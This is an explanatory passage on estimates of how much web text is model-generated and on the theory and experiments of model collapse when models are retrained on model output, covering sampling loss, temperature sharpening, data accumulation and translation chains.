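Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody knows which recent web pages are model-generated. Visokay and colleagues therefore had to use benchmarks, and they excluded texts that resembled EditLens's training data. Including those texts would have raised EditLens's apparent sensitivity on fully generated English text from 0.725 to 0.899 and lowered the estimated prevalence by roughly a fifth.

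Their statistical model extends the correction to two detectors. In a group of pages with prevalence θ, the chance that both detectors flag a page is

P(both flag) = θ · s₁ · s₂ + (1 − θ) · φ₁ · φ₂

and similar formulas cover the other outcomes. This assumes that the detectors make their mistakes independently, which held on human pages but not on model-generated ones. The model is Bayesian: it starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows the ranges to those that fit the flags, the control crawls and the benchmarks together. Uncertainty about the error rates therefore carries over into the estimate of θ. The researchers did this separately for groups of pages defined by language, length, type of domain and position in the web's network of links, then weighted each group by its number of pages in the crawl.

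For August 2026 the model gives a prevalence of 23.6%, with a 95% probability of being between 22.9% and 24.4%. Prevalence grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. It varied widely between kinds of page:

| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
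| .gov | 5.8% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |

A site is central if many other well-linked sites link to it. The most central of the six groups consists of about 900 domains, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and the least central consists of personal sites and the sites of small businesses and local organizations. The two least central groups accounted for 78.8% of the growth since December 2021, which is only somewhat more than their 70.5% share of the pages.

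The range of 22.9% to 24.4% is much too narrow because it assumes that the detectors' accuracy changed once, after 2021, and then stayed the same. When the researchers let accuracy drift from crawl to crawl in a pilot, the final prevalence ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. The versions with and without drift fitted the data about equally well, because a rise in flags can come from more model-generated pages or more false positives. False positives could be rising if people are starting to write like chatbots, though it is hard to believe that this explains most of such a large increase.

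The second detector, Binoculars, also contributed little because it was barely better than chance on actual web pages, so the estimate depends mainly on EditLens. The model still implies a prevalence of about 2% in December 2021, when the true figure must have been close to zero. The figure for pages without English is the least certain, since it comes from one detector and uses benchmark texts from 2023-era models that include no French, Spanish or Japanese. Under other reasonable assumptions, that figure ranged from 13.3% to 18.4%. The best available figure for the whole crawl is still about a quarter, and prevalence was lower on central, government and university sites under every reasonable set of assumptions.

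### Why published estimates disagree

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, reports that for July 2026, EditLens flagged 10% of a random sample of 10,000 English pages and over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. The National covered the study in *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026).

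The two figures are compatible, since most of the web is old. If 35% of new pages and hardly any old ones are flagged, an overall rate of 10% implies that a little under 30% of the pages are new. But the 35% figure has a weak basis, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to Pew Research Center's notes on its methods. The figure therefore rests on at most about 1,500 pages, and dated pages are not a random sample.

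Pew's 10% is harder to reconcile with the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues report for English pages, because both teams used EditLens on Common Crawl within a month of each other. Pew did not correct for detection errors, but doing so would raise its figure only to about 13%, given its false-positive rate of about 1% and a sensitivity of 72.5%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from which pages and text each team analyzed. Visokay and colleagues dropped short pages and extracted the main text, while Pew used the whole text of each page, which can include menus and footers. Visokay and colleagues estimate that without these steps EditLens would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but the whole range is above 10%, so part of the difference remains unexplained.

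Other studies count only new text. According to Visokay and colleagues, the company Graphite found that nearly half of newly published English articles were primarily model-written, and that this share was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. A stable share of new articles can still raise the model-written share of the whole web as new pages are added. But it would not by itself make that share grow faster, so either people are publishing more or the model-written share of other kinds of pages is rising.

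Dolezal and colleagues (2026) found that about 35% of new English pages in the Internet Archive were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. This matches Pew's figure for dated pages, but partly by coincidence. Pew's figure covers more than three years of publishing, and Dolezal and colleagues sampled one page per site, which gives a small blog as much weight as a large newspaper.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looks for whole sites, rather than individual pages, whose prose is mostly model-generated. He and Govindan ran the Binoculars detector on 15 pages per site and trained a classifier on the spread of the scores. In tests on sites they had generated themselves, pooling pages cut the share the classifier missed from 15.2% with one page per site to 1.5% with 15. It wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites. In crawls from January to July 2026, it flagged 20.9% of sites, which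 they consider a lower bound because Binoculars misses text from the newest models.

The estimate depends heavily on the dates chosen. An earlier study by the same group, *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025), flagged 4.3% of sites crawled between 2020 and 2025, 7.25% of sites crawled only after ChatGPT's release, and 10.1% of sites first crawled in 2024 or 2025.

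Machine translation needs a separate count because the other studies probably miss most of it. Even a detector of AI text retrained to recognize machine translations did little better than chance. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson et al., 2024) examined web sentences that had a translation elsewhere on the web and found that 57.1% of them existed in at least three languages, often in versions poor enough to suggest machine translation. The sample leaves out every sentence without a translation, so this figure is not an estimate of how much of the whole web is machine-translated.

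| Study | What it counts | Corrected for errors? | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, any language, August 2026 | Yes | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | No | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | No | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | False positives only | Nearly 50% |
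| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, one per site, mid-2025 | No | 35% |
| He and Govindan | English-language sites, early 2026 | No, but few false positives | At least 20.9% |

### From web pages to training tokens

None of these figures is the share of model-generated text in a training set. Models train on tokens, and long pages contain more of them. Visokay and colleagues found the highest prevalence on long pages, so the share of tokens is probably higher than the share of pages. For example, if short, medium and long pages averaged 100, 200 and 800 words, then by their estimates the 24% of pages with model-generated text would hold about 28% of the words. People wrote some of those words, because a page counts even if a model only revised it.

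Developers also discard most of what they crawl. He and Govindan applied the quality filter from Dolma, an open pretraining dataset, to 50 million pages. Only 27.1% were in English, had at least 200 tokens and passed the filter, and removing pages that mostly repeated others on the same site left 20.7%. Dropping short pages or using a quality filter that rewards fluent prose would raise the share of model-generated text, while favouring central sites or older crawls would lower it. The studies do not report prevalence before and after filtering, so a developer has to measure it on the filtered corpus.

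Deliberate synthesis can matter more than either effect. DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens in Trinity Large's data mix. If the other 12 trillion tokens had contained 24% model-generated text, the whole mix would have been about 54% model-generated. Developers know how much text they generated themselves, so they need to estimate the model-generated share of only the remaining text.

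### A screening score for a corpus of unknown origin

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi et al., 2026) proposes a score for checking whether a corpus looks contaminated before any training. Computing it requires no labeled model-generated text and no access to the models that may have written the corpus. The score uses three measurements: the diversity of the vocabulary, how steeply the frequency of words and phrases falls from common to rare, and how much each document's predictability varies across three small language models. Model-generated text should have a less diverse vocabulary, a steeper fall in frequency and less variation across the models.

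The program averages each measurement over the documents, leaving out the most extreme 10% at either end, and puts the three averages into a list f. It then measures how far f is from the average μ for human text of the same kind:

score = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

This score is the Mahalanobis distance. The matrix Σ records how much each measurement varies in human text and how the measurements vary together, so a deviation counts for less if human text often deviates in that direction. The threshold comes from the scores of a separate set of human texts.

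Myakala and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 5%, but the rate they got depended heavily on which documents they used to set the threshold. When they used the same 15 documents from which they had calculated μ and Σ, the rate was 21.1% for legal, clinical and encyclopedic text. When they used a separate set of 100 documents, it was between 4.4% and 6.7% in every genre. This suggests that any detector's threshold should be set on documents that weren't used to fit it, although a program had generated the texts from templates in every genre except source code.

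The evidence that the score detects contamination is thin. In the main test, Myakala and colleagues built 36 tiny corpora from eight ordinary sentences and six repetitive templates. The score ranked the corpora by contamination with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Vocabulary diversity alone reached 0.97, so the more elaborate formula added nothing. They also tried removing the most suspicious parts of a contaminated corpus before training a small model on eight invented facts. The model learned nearly all the facts without any removal, which left little room for improvement, and removing 75% of the corpus deleted some of the facts. They have not yet compared the score with Binoculars or Fast-DetectGPT, or tested it on text from models trained on other models' output.

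All three measurements describe single documents, so averaging them can't reveal a collection that is narrow as a whole. A corpus can also score high, meaning it is far from the reference, because it contains model-generated text, because it belongs to another genre, or even because its vocabulary is unusually rich. Whatever the cause, the score doesn't estimate how much of the corpus is model-generated. For a corpus of unknown origin, it is currently better to take a random sample, run a detector that has been tested on older text of the same kind, and apply the correction formula.

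## Calculating what repeated training on model output does to a distribution

The effect of model-generated text on later models depends on more than its share of the corpus. In a closed loop, where each model learns from text generated by its predecessors, two mechanisms can narrow the distribution, and both are simple enough to work out by hand. Sampling loss occurs because a finite sample of text omits some rare words. Sharpening occurs because developers usually generate text with settings that favour likely words. Generating more text reduces sampling loss but does not affect sharpening.

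### Sampling loss

Suppose a word makes up a share p of a model's output, and the model generates n tokens. Each token is some other word with probability 1 − p, so the chance that the word never appears is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

We expect the word to appear np times. The chance that it is absent is 37% when np is 1 and 0.7% when np is 5.

The effect of training on model output depends on the model being trained. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a simple model that sets the probability of each word after a given context to the share of times that word followed the context in the training text. A word that never followed the context gets a probability of zero, so the model never generates it there. Under replacement, where each generation's text replaces all earlier text, the word can never return in that context.

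Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how these losses build up. A word that occurs c times in the original corpus has disappeared by generation k with a probability of about e^(−c·gₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − e^(−gₖ). This gives:

| Occurrences in the original corpus | Lost after 1 generation | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
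| 1 | 37% | 63% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.9% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Overall variety declines much more slowly. Let v be the chance that two tokens drawn at random from a model's output are different words, which is one minus the chance that Yule's K estimates. Seddik and colleagues prove that on average

v(next generation) = (1 − 1/n) · v(this generation)

The next model's word shares are those of an n-token sample. Two random draws from that sample pick the same token with probability 1/n. Otherwise they pick two separate tokens, which are different words with probability v. Each generation therefore multiplies v by 1 − 1/n on average. For n = 1,000, v takes about 700 generations to halve, and most of the rare words disappear well before then.

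Eventually only one word is left, and each word's chance of being that word equals its original share. If two synonyms start at 70% and 30%, the less common one replaces the other in 30% of runs. Averaged over many runs, sampling loss leaves a word's share unchanged, but in each run the share changes at random until it reaches 0% or 100%, where it stays.

The relevant n is the number of tokens that follow one context, not the size of the corpus. Seddik and colleagues point out that a language has so many contexts that n is small for most of them, and the loss in each is faster than the size of the corpus would suggest. A neural network reduces the effect because it applies what it learned in one context to others and can give some probability to a word it has never seen in the current context.

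The factor 1 − 1/n also appears when the model is a Gaussian, or bell curve. Fit a mean and a variance to n points, draw n new points from the fitted curve, and repeat. If the current variance is σ², the next fitted variance is on average

σ² − σ²/n = (1 − 1/n) · σ²

The variance falls by σ²/n each generation because the fitted mean shifts toward the sampled points, so they lie closer to it than to the true mean. With n = 100, 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations.

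Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by n − 1 instead of n when they compute the variance. The variance averaged over many runs then stays constant, but Suresh and colleagues prove that the variance in each run still goes to zero. This happens because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. A fall of 50% followed by a rise of 50% leaves 75% of the original variance, so the variance shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average constant. The time the variance takes to shrink grows roughly in proportion to n.

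### Sharpening

Sharpening would happen even with unlimited text. Suppose people use one synonym 70% of the time and another 30%, and a model learns these shares exactly. Its developer then generates text at a temperature of 0.7. This raises the odds between the two words, 7 to 3, to the power 1/0.7, which makes them about 3.4 to 1, or 77% and 23%. If the next model learns those shares exactly and also generates at 0.7, the distortion compounds:

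odds after k generations = (7/3)^((1/0.7)ᵏ)

| Generation | More common word | Less common word |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 77% | 23% |
| 2 | 85% | 15% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 0.6% |

Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 for three generations has the same effect as sampling once at 0.7³, or about 0.34. A temperature that narrows the distribution only mildly in one generation can therefore narrow it severely over repeated training.

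Top-k and top-p are other such settings. With top-k sampling, a model chooses only among the k most likely tokens, and with top-p sampling, only among the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists low temperatures and very small values of k or p as ways to remove rare options from a generated corpus. Top-k and top-p sampling can delete a word in one generation, however much text the model writes.

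### How well the two mechanisms match translationese

Sampling loss resembles simplification because both produce text with a narrower vocabulary than comparable original text. Sharpening resembles normalization because both make the most conventional choice more common than usual. These similarities help in deciding what to measure, but they are only partial.

Sampling loss removes rare words and sentence patterns by chance, whereas a translator simplifies for a reason, such as the difficulty of a passage. Sharpening also narrows the vocabulary, so a falling type-token ratio doesn't show which mechanism is responsible. Sharpening favours the current model's most probable outputs, which may not match the conventions of human writers. If a model already overuses "delve", sharpening will make the word even more common. Interference in translation matches neither mechanism. Its nearest counterpart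 is the errors and quirks that a model learns from an earlier model's output.

An experimenter can distinguish sampling loss from sharpening by repeating the loop with more text per generation. The extra text proportionally slows the narrowing caused by sampling loss but doesn't change the pace of narrowing caused by sharpening.

### The experiment that made model collapse famous

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues popularized the term "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, first posted in 2023 and published in *Nature* in July 2024. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about the tail of the distribution, from late collapse, in which its output has little in common with the original distribution and often varies much less. They attribute collapse to finite samples, models too limited to represent the data (such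 as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks), and training procedures that fail to find the best fit. Their theorems show that word counts and bell curves both lose all their variety when each model is trained only on the previous model's output.

In the language experiment, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into 64-token blocks and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each one, producing a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process, running each version of the experiment five times. When they kept none of the original data, perplexity on real articles (lower is better) rose from 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the models got only slightly worse. In one example, a prompt about medieval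 church towers led the ninth generation to list jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

This experiment doesn't isolate the mechanism in the theorems. The models generated text by five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and outputs the most probable final one. Beam search makes no random draws and strongly favours probable text, so it is an extreme form of sharpening. This partly fits the results, in which later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability.

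Later models also generated some text that the first model would never have produced, which neither sampling loss nor sharpening explains. Shumailov and colleagues attribute it to errors that accumulate from model to model. To test whether repeated phrases were the cause, they penalized repetition, but this made the models worse and doubled their perplexity compared with the original.

### Replacement and accumulation

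The web does not delete its old pages whenever a developer releases a model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared replacement with accumulation, in which each generation's text joins everything that came before. They trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories containing 470 million tokens. Each model then generated a new dataset of the same size, at a temperature of either 0.3 or 1. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment was model-generated.)

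Under replacement, the average of −log p on held-out stories rose with every generation, and it rose faster at the lower temperature. Under accumulation it stayed level or fell. The accumulating models also trained on more data, so the researchers ran a control in which each dataset was entirely synthetic but grew to the same size. Those models still got worse, though more slowly. The amount of data therefore explains only part of the benefit, and the rest comes from keeping the old text.

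Linear regression shows why. Suppose the true relation between inputs and outputs is y = x·w plus random noise. Each model estimates w from the data, then generates new outputs from its own estimate with fresh noise. Let E be the expected error of the first model, which trained only on real data. Under replacement, every round adds its own error to the errors it inherited, so after n generations the error is

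E · (1 + 1 + … + 1) = E · n

Under accumulation, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data, so its noise shifts the estimate by only 1/i as much. Squaring that shift gives

E · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < E · π²/6 ≈ 1.64 · E

The control with growing synthetic datasets lies in between, with a sum of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n:

| Generation | Replacement | Synthetic only, but growing | Accumulation |
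|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

(Errors as multiples of E.)

The values in the middle column grow without limit, but only as the logarithm of n. With accumulation, the error stays below a fixed bound, but collecting more real data would still be better, cutting the error to roughly a tenth by the tenth generation.

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, extended the positive result for regression to maximum-likelihood training in general, which pretraining uses. Under standard assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. They also constructed cases that violate some of those assumptions, where models can collapse arbitrarily fast even though the original data stays in the training set.

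However, a distribution can lose its tail even when the average error rises only slowly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models that generate pictures of faces. Under accumulation, the error rose slowly, and the later pictures still varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories.

The regression also leaves out sharpening, because each model's output is as noisy as the original data. Accumulation works well against sampling loss but only weakly against sharpening. For the two synonyms at a temperature of 0.7, it slows the drift but doesn't stop it. After three generations, the accumulated text uses them 78% and 22% of the time, compared with 92% and 8% under replacement. The split reaches 90% and 10% after about 20 generations and keeps widening. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves a general version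 of this result for loops that keep a fixed original dataset while synthetic data comes to outnumber it. Low temperatures lead to collapse onto a few outputs, and high temperatures also erase the information in the original data.

### Why even 1% of synthetic data can set a limit

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion: as little as 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. They too used linear regression, but looked at a single round of training on a mixture. Real data follows the relation w, and synthetic data follows a slightly different relation, w + δ. If a share λ of the training data is synthetic, a model with plenty of data learns roughly the weighted average:

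(1 − λ) · w + λ · (w + δ) = w + λδ

Its squared error is then about λ² times the squared size of δ. More data in the same proportions cannot reduce this error, because it comes from the mixture itself. The collapse is called "strong" because it is permanent, but the error isn't necessarily large. At λ = 1%, it is one ten-thousandth of the error of a model trained only on the synthetic data. At 24%, the estimated share of model-generated pages on the web, it is about 6%, and at 50% it is a quarter.

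The theory also predicts that larger models generally degrade more when the synthetic data is poor, but that this trend can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples. Experiments with GPT-2 on short stories supported these predictions.

The disagreement with Gerstgrasser and colleagues comes mostly from δ. In their loop, synthetic data differs from real data only through sampling error, which averages out to zero and shrinks as the batches grow. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a difference that stays the same however much data there is. Sharpening and any persistent quirk of the generating model both produce this kind of difference. The fingerprints described earlier are evidence that such quirks exist, so the assumption is realistic, but the size of δ for a modern model has to be measured.

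Seddik and colleagues also studied mixtures, training each generation of the counting model on the same N original tokens plus n tokens from the latest model. They conclude that n should be exponentially smaller than N to keep the word shares close to those of the first model. This limit comes from an upper bound on the drift, so keeping n below it guarantees that the shares stay close, but exceeding it does not necessarily make them drift far.

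Their exact formula for variety is more reassuring. Learning from N original tokens initially loses a fraction 1/N of the variety v. According to the formula, the loop raises the total loss to at most about 1.5/N, even if synthetic tokens vastly outnumber the original ones. The original text pulls every generation back to the same starting point, so the errors cannot build up.

Which old text a developer keeps also matters. In simulations by Seddik and colleagues, training on the output of the last few models delayed total collapse but did not prevent it. When they drew each training set at random from all generations, including the original data, only one of 100 runs collapsed within 500 generations, although each training set contained just ten tokens.

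### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers for *Position* and found eight definitions. Three concern average error: a catastrophic rise, any rise at all, or growth without limit. Four describe a distorted distribution: vanishing variance, loss or blurring of whole clusters of data, loss of the tail, or the appearance of things that were never in the real data. The eighth is a change in how fast a model improves with more data.

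Collapse has so many definitions that researchers can disagree about whether the same graph shows it. In a 2023 experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

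Schaeffer and colleagues also found shifting definitions within the *Nature* work. Shumailov and colleagues define collapse as a distribution losing first its tail and later its resemblance to the original, but they also prove that, for bell curves, the expected distance from the original grows without limit. That distance grows because the mean drifts, not because the variance shrinks. In the language experiment, perplexity levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, and the text became more typical of the original model. This isn't collapse under the definitions based on unlimited error or blurred clusters, but the strange new sentences do count under the definition based on things that were never in the real data.

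The main theoretical results can be compared by their assumptions:

| Work | Training data | How synthetic data differs from real data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues (theorems) | The last model's output | Sampling error | All variety disappears |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | All earlier data plus new output | Sampling error | Average error stays below 1.64 times the first model's |
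| Seddik and colleagues (mixtures) | Original data plus the last model's output | Sampling error | Variety survives, and word shares drift within limits |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | Real data plus a fixed share of synthetic data | A lasting difference | Some error remains however much data there is |

Schaeffer and colleagues consider accumulation the realistic case and expect no catastrophic rise in average error. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments. They do expect models to lose parts of the tail, but don't know how much or how fast. They argue, among other things, that total collapse in the word-count model takes a number of generations proportional to the size of the dataset. With around a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing it. This is a good reason not to worry about a model that repeats a single word, but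 it doesn't apply to rare words, because a word's survival depends on its own count. Even in a quadrillion tokens, a word that occurs once has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation under replacement.

They also acknowledge that accumulation had been proven to help only with average error, and that nobody had yet connected accumulation or replacement to the other definitions. The tail probably matters more to someone judging a corpus, but there is less mathematical theory about it.

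### Loops with several models

On the real web, a model's training data includes text from many other models. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, analyzed a group of developers who each have some private data, share a public dataset and retrain on a pool of text from everyone's models. Using linear theory and experiments on language models, they found that a model can benefit from other models' output when that output contains things missing from its own data, but that the models' performance on shared tasks also becomes more alike.

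Suppose one developer's human text uses a certain word in 70% of the possible places and another's uses it in 30%. Each developer trains a model on a mix of half its own human text and half pooled output from both models, with no sharpening. The pool settles at 50%, and the two models settle at 60% and 40%. Each model has learned from the other developer's data, and the gap between them has halved. The average across both models hasn't changed, so a test of the pool alone would miss the homogenization, meaning the fall in variation between models.

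Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, study models that train on one another's output in any pattern. The weight wᵢⱼ is the share of model i's synthetic data that comes from model j. Each model has an amplification factor βᵢ, an upper bound on how much retraining can amplify a small disturbance in its synthetic data. This factor increases with the ratio of synthetic to real data. Near an equilibrium, disturbances die out if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries βᵢ · wᵢⱼ is below 1.

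That eigenvalue is at least as large as the gain of any closed circuit of arrows, which is the geometric mean of β · w along the circuit. Suppose a careless developer's model has β = 2, a careful developer's has β = 0.3, and each trains only on the other's synthetic text. The gain is √(2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.77, so the pair is stable, because the careful model damps the disturbances that the careless one amplifies. If the careless model instead takes 60% of its synthetic text from itself, that circuit alone has a gain of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the guarantee fails. (The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the pair might still be stable.)

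A model's safety depends partly on the practices of other developers, who may be impossible to identify from the text. Wei and colleagues prove that exchanging synthetic data reduces the differences between models, by an amount that depends on which models train on which others' output. Their experiments used artificial data and small images, so the support for the results on language comes from theory and from the experiments of Vu and colleagues.

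### How little human text can stabilize a loop

In June 2026, several outlets reported a simple cure for model collapse. Caswell (2026), in *The internet is full of AI slop*, wrote that tiny amounts of human data may be enough. *Comment empêcher l'effondrement des IA ?* (2026), from the French site Techno-Science.net, reported that a single human example in a large amount of artificial data prevents collapse, and credited a study in *Physical Review Letters* without naming its authors. The description matches *Lost in Retraining* by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), a preprint from a year earlier with the same result for the same class of models.

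That class is the exponential families, which include bell curves and word-count models. Fitting such a model by maximum likelihood makes certain averages in the model equal to those in the data. The next sample has the same averages in expectation, so they wander at random until they reach a value from which they can't move. This is the sampling loss described above, in a more general form. Jangjoo and colleagues then added m data points from an outside source in every generation. They found that the model's parameters θ keep moving but settle into a stable long-run distribution:

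probability of θ ∝ e^(−2m · KL(q ‖ θ))

Here q is the outside source, and KL is the mismatch measure from the discussion of pretraining. The number of synthetic data points doesn't appear in the formula. In the cases analyzed, one outside point per generation was enough to keep the model from getting stuck, even as the amount of synthetic data grew without limit.

The press accounts left out two important details. The loop needs a new outside example in every generation, not one example once. And avoiding total collapse is a low bar. For a word with a share q in human text, the formula implies that its share in the loop varies around q with a standard deviation of

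√(q(1 − q) / (2m + 1))

With q = 30% and one human token per generation, the standard deviation of the word's share is 26 percentage points, so the word is sometimes nearly absent and sometimes dominant. Reducing the standard deviation to one point takes about 1,050 human tokens per generation. Rare words are harder to preserve. If a word makes up one in a million human tokens and has disappeared from the loop, one human token per generation would reintroduce it once every million generations on average.

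Jangjoo and colleagues caution that large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes, and the French report lists a test on large commercial models as the next step. Their calculation for human data also assumes that each model samples from its own distribution without sharpening it. When sampling sharpens the distribution, the proportion of human text matters as well as the number of human tokens. For the synonyms at 70% and 30%, sampled at a temperature of 0.7, the split settles at about 78% and 22% if half of each generation's training text is new human text. It settles at about 96% and 4% if one-tenth is human text, and the less common synonym almost disappears if there is one human example among millions of synthetic ones.

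## Measuring what happens to language over generations of retraining

Sampling loss and sharpening should both remove rare words from a language in a closed loop, but the formulas don't predict which words and constructions will disappear from real text, or how fast. Researchers have to measure this by running the loop and counting the words and constructions in each generation's output.

### Ten generations of machine translation

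Aranberri and Pascual (2025), in *Propagating machine translation traits to predict potential impact on the target language*, built a chain of English-to-Spanish translation systems:

1. They took 409 million sentence pairs collected from web crawls and set aside 1 million at random as a test set.
2. They trained a baseline system on 8 million other pairs.
3. The baseline translated the English half of a new batch of 8 million pairs, and the next system trained on that English and the machine-made Spanish.
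4. They repeated the third step until ten systems had followed the baseline.
5. Each system translated the English half of the test set, and the researchers compared the result with the original Spanish.

The original Spanish had 299,158 distinct words. The baseline's translation had about 51,000 fewer (17.15%), and the next system's had only 2,339 fewer than the baseline's (0.94%). No later system lost more than that, and the tenth gained 68 words.

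Nearly all of the loss was in rare words. In the first pass, the number of words that occurred fewer than ten times fell by more than 45,000, while the number that occurred over 1,000 times hardly changed.

Grammar was more stable. The variety of word forms, measured by entropy, dropped in the first pass and then stayed level. The order of parts of speech differed from the original by only 1.23 percentage points more in the tenth generation than in the baseline. To check whether the Spanish was becoming more like English, the researchers trained a model on sequences of English parts of speech and had it predict the Spanish ones. Its predictions got slightly worse with each generation, so there was no sign of growing interference from English, though the 17 word categories may be too coarse to reveal it.

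### Why the first pass did most of the damage

Aranberri and Pascual's explanation is that a translation system can't reproduce some of the variety in human language, but the next system can easily imitate what is left. For example, if a system that always outputs the most probable option translates a word the same way every time, its successor learns to always use that translation, so no more variety can be lost. Such extreme sharpening causes all its loss of variety in one generation, whereas sampling at a temperature of 0.7 spreads the loss over several. In real systems, less common translations survive in some contexts, but the next system can learn those contexts too.

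The English source text also kept the chain stable. Every system had to translate 8 million new English sentences from the web, including their rare words and names, into Spanish. A model that writes freely has no source text, so its losses could continue for longer.

The 17.15% figure is uncertain. Nobody filtered the web text, so some of the lost words were probably misspellings. But the "original" Spanish may include machine translations that had already lost some rare words.

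### Why the diversity measures disagree

All three standard measures of vocabulary (the type-token ratio, MTLD and Yule's K) showed a loss of diversity in the first pass but diverged after that. The type-token ratio rose slightly and levelled off, MTLD fluctuated between 68 and 71, and Yule's K showed diversity steadily increasing, even though the total number of distinct words was still falling.

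This is partly because Aranberri and Pascual calculated each measure on batches of 1,000 sentences (about 17,000 words) and averaged the results. A word that occurs three times in the whole test set appears in at most three of the 1,000 batches, so losing it barely affects the average.

Another weakness of Yule's K is that it depends almost entirely on the most common words. If the article "la" makes up 4% of a text, it adds 10,000 × 0.04² = 16 points to K. If its share falls to 3.9%, it adds 15.2. A word that occurs once adds nothing, because the formula subtracts the total number of words from the sum of squared word counts. Articles and pronouns became less frequent over the generations, which probably explains why K improved while rare words were disappearing.

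A better way to test whether a corpus has lost its rare words is to count the distinct words in the whole corpus, grouped by how often they occur, and compare the counts with those from a human-written corpus of the same size and kind.

### Vocabulary, grammar and meaning in free text

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, fine-tuned OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, on human examples of one of three tasks: summarizing news, completing scientific abstracts, or writing stories. The fine-tuned model then wrote a synthetic version of the whole training set, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of OPT-350M on that alone. They repeated this until they had six models.

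They measured vocabulary by the type-token ratio and by the share of three-word sequences that were distinct. For grammar, they drew each sentence as a tree of grammatical relations and measured how much the trees differed. For meaning, they turned each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its content and measured the average distance between sentences. The table gives the values for human text, the first model and the sixth model:

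| Measure (%) | News summaries | Scientific abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 7.4 → 6.0 → 3.7 | 3.1 → 2.1 → 1.7 | 2.2 → 0.8 → 0.6 |
| Distinct three-word sequences | 81 → 69 → 49 | 75 → 48 → 30 | 71 → 44 → 39 |
| Grammatical diversity | 3.2 → 1.7 → 0.8 | 4.5 → 3.8 → 4.1 | 4.8 → 4.2 → 2.0 |
| Diversity of meaning | 47 → 47 → 47 | 40 → 39 → 37 | 44 → 41 → 43 |

Vocabulary became less varied in all three tasks, and grammar became much less varied in two of them. Diversity of meaning, measured by the average distance between sentences, hardly changed, but that average can stay the same while particular facts disappear. *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) reports that when models were trained repeatedly on their predecessors' medical answers, the diseases and chemicals they mentioned matched those in the reference answers less and less.

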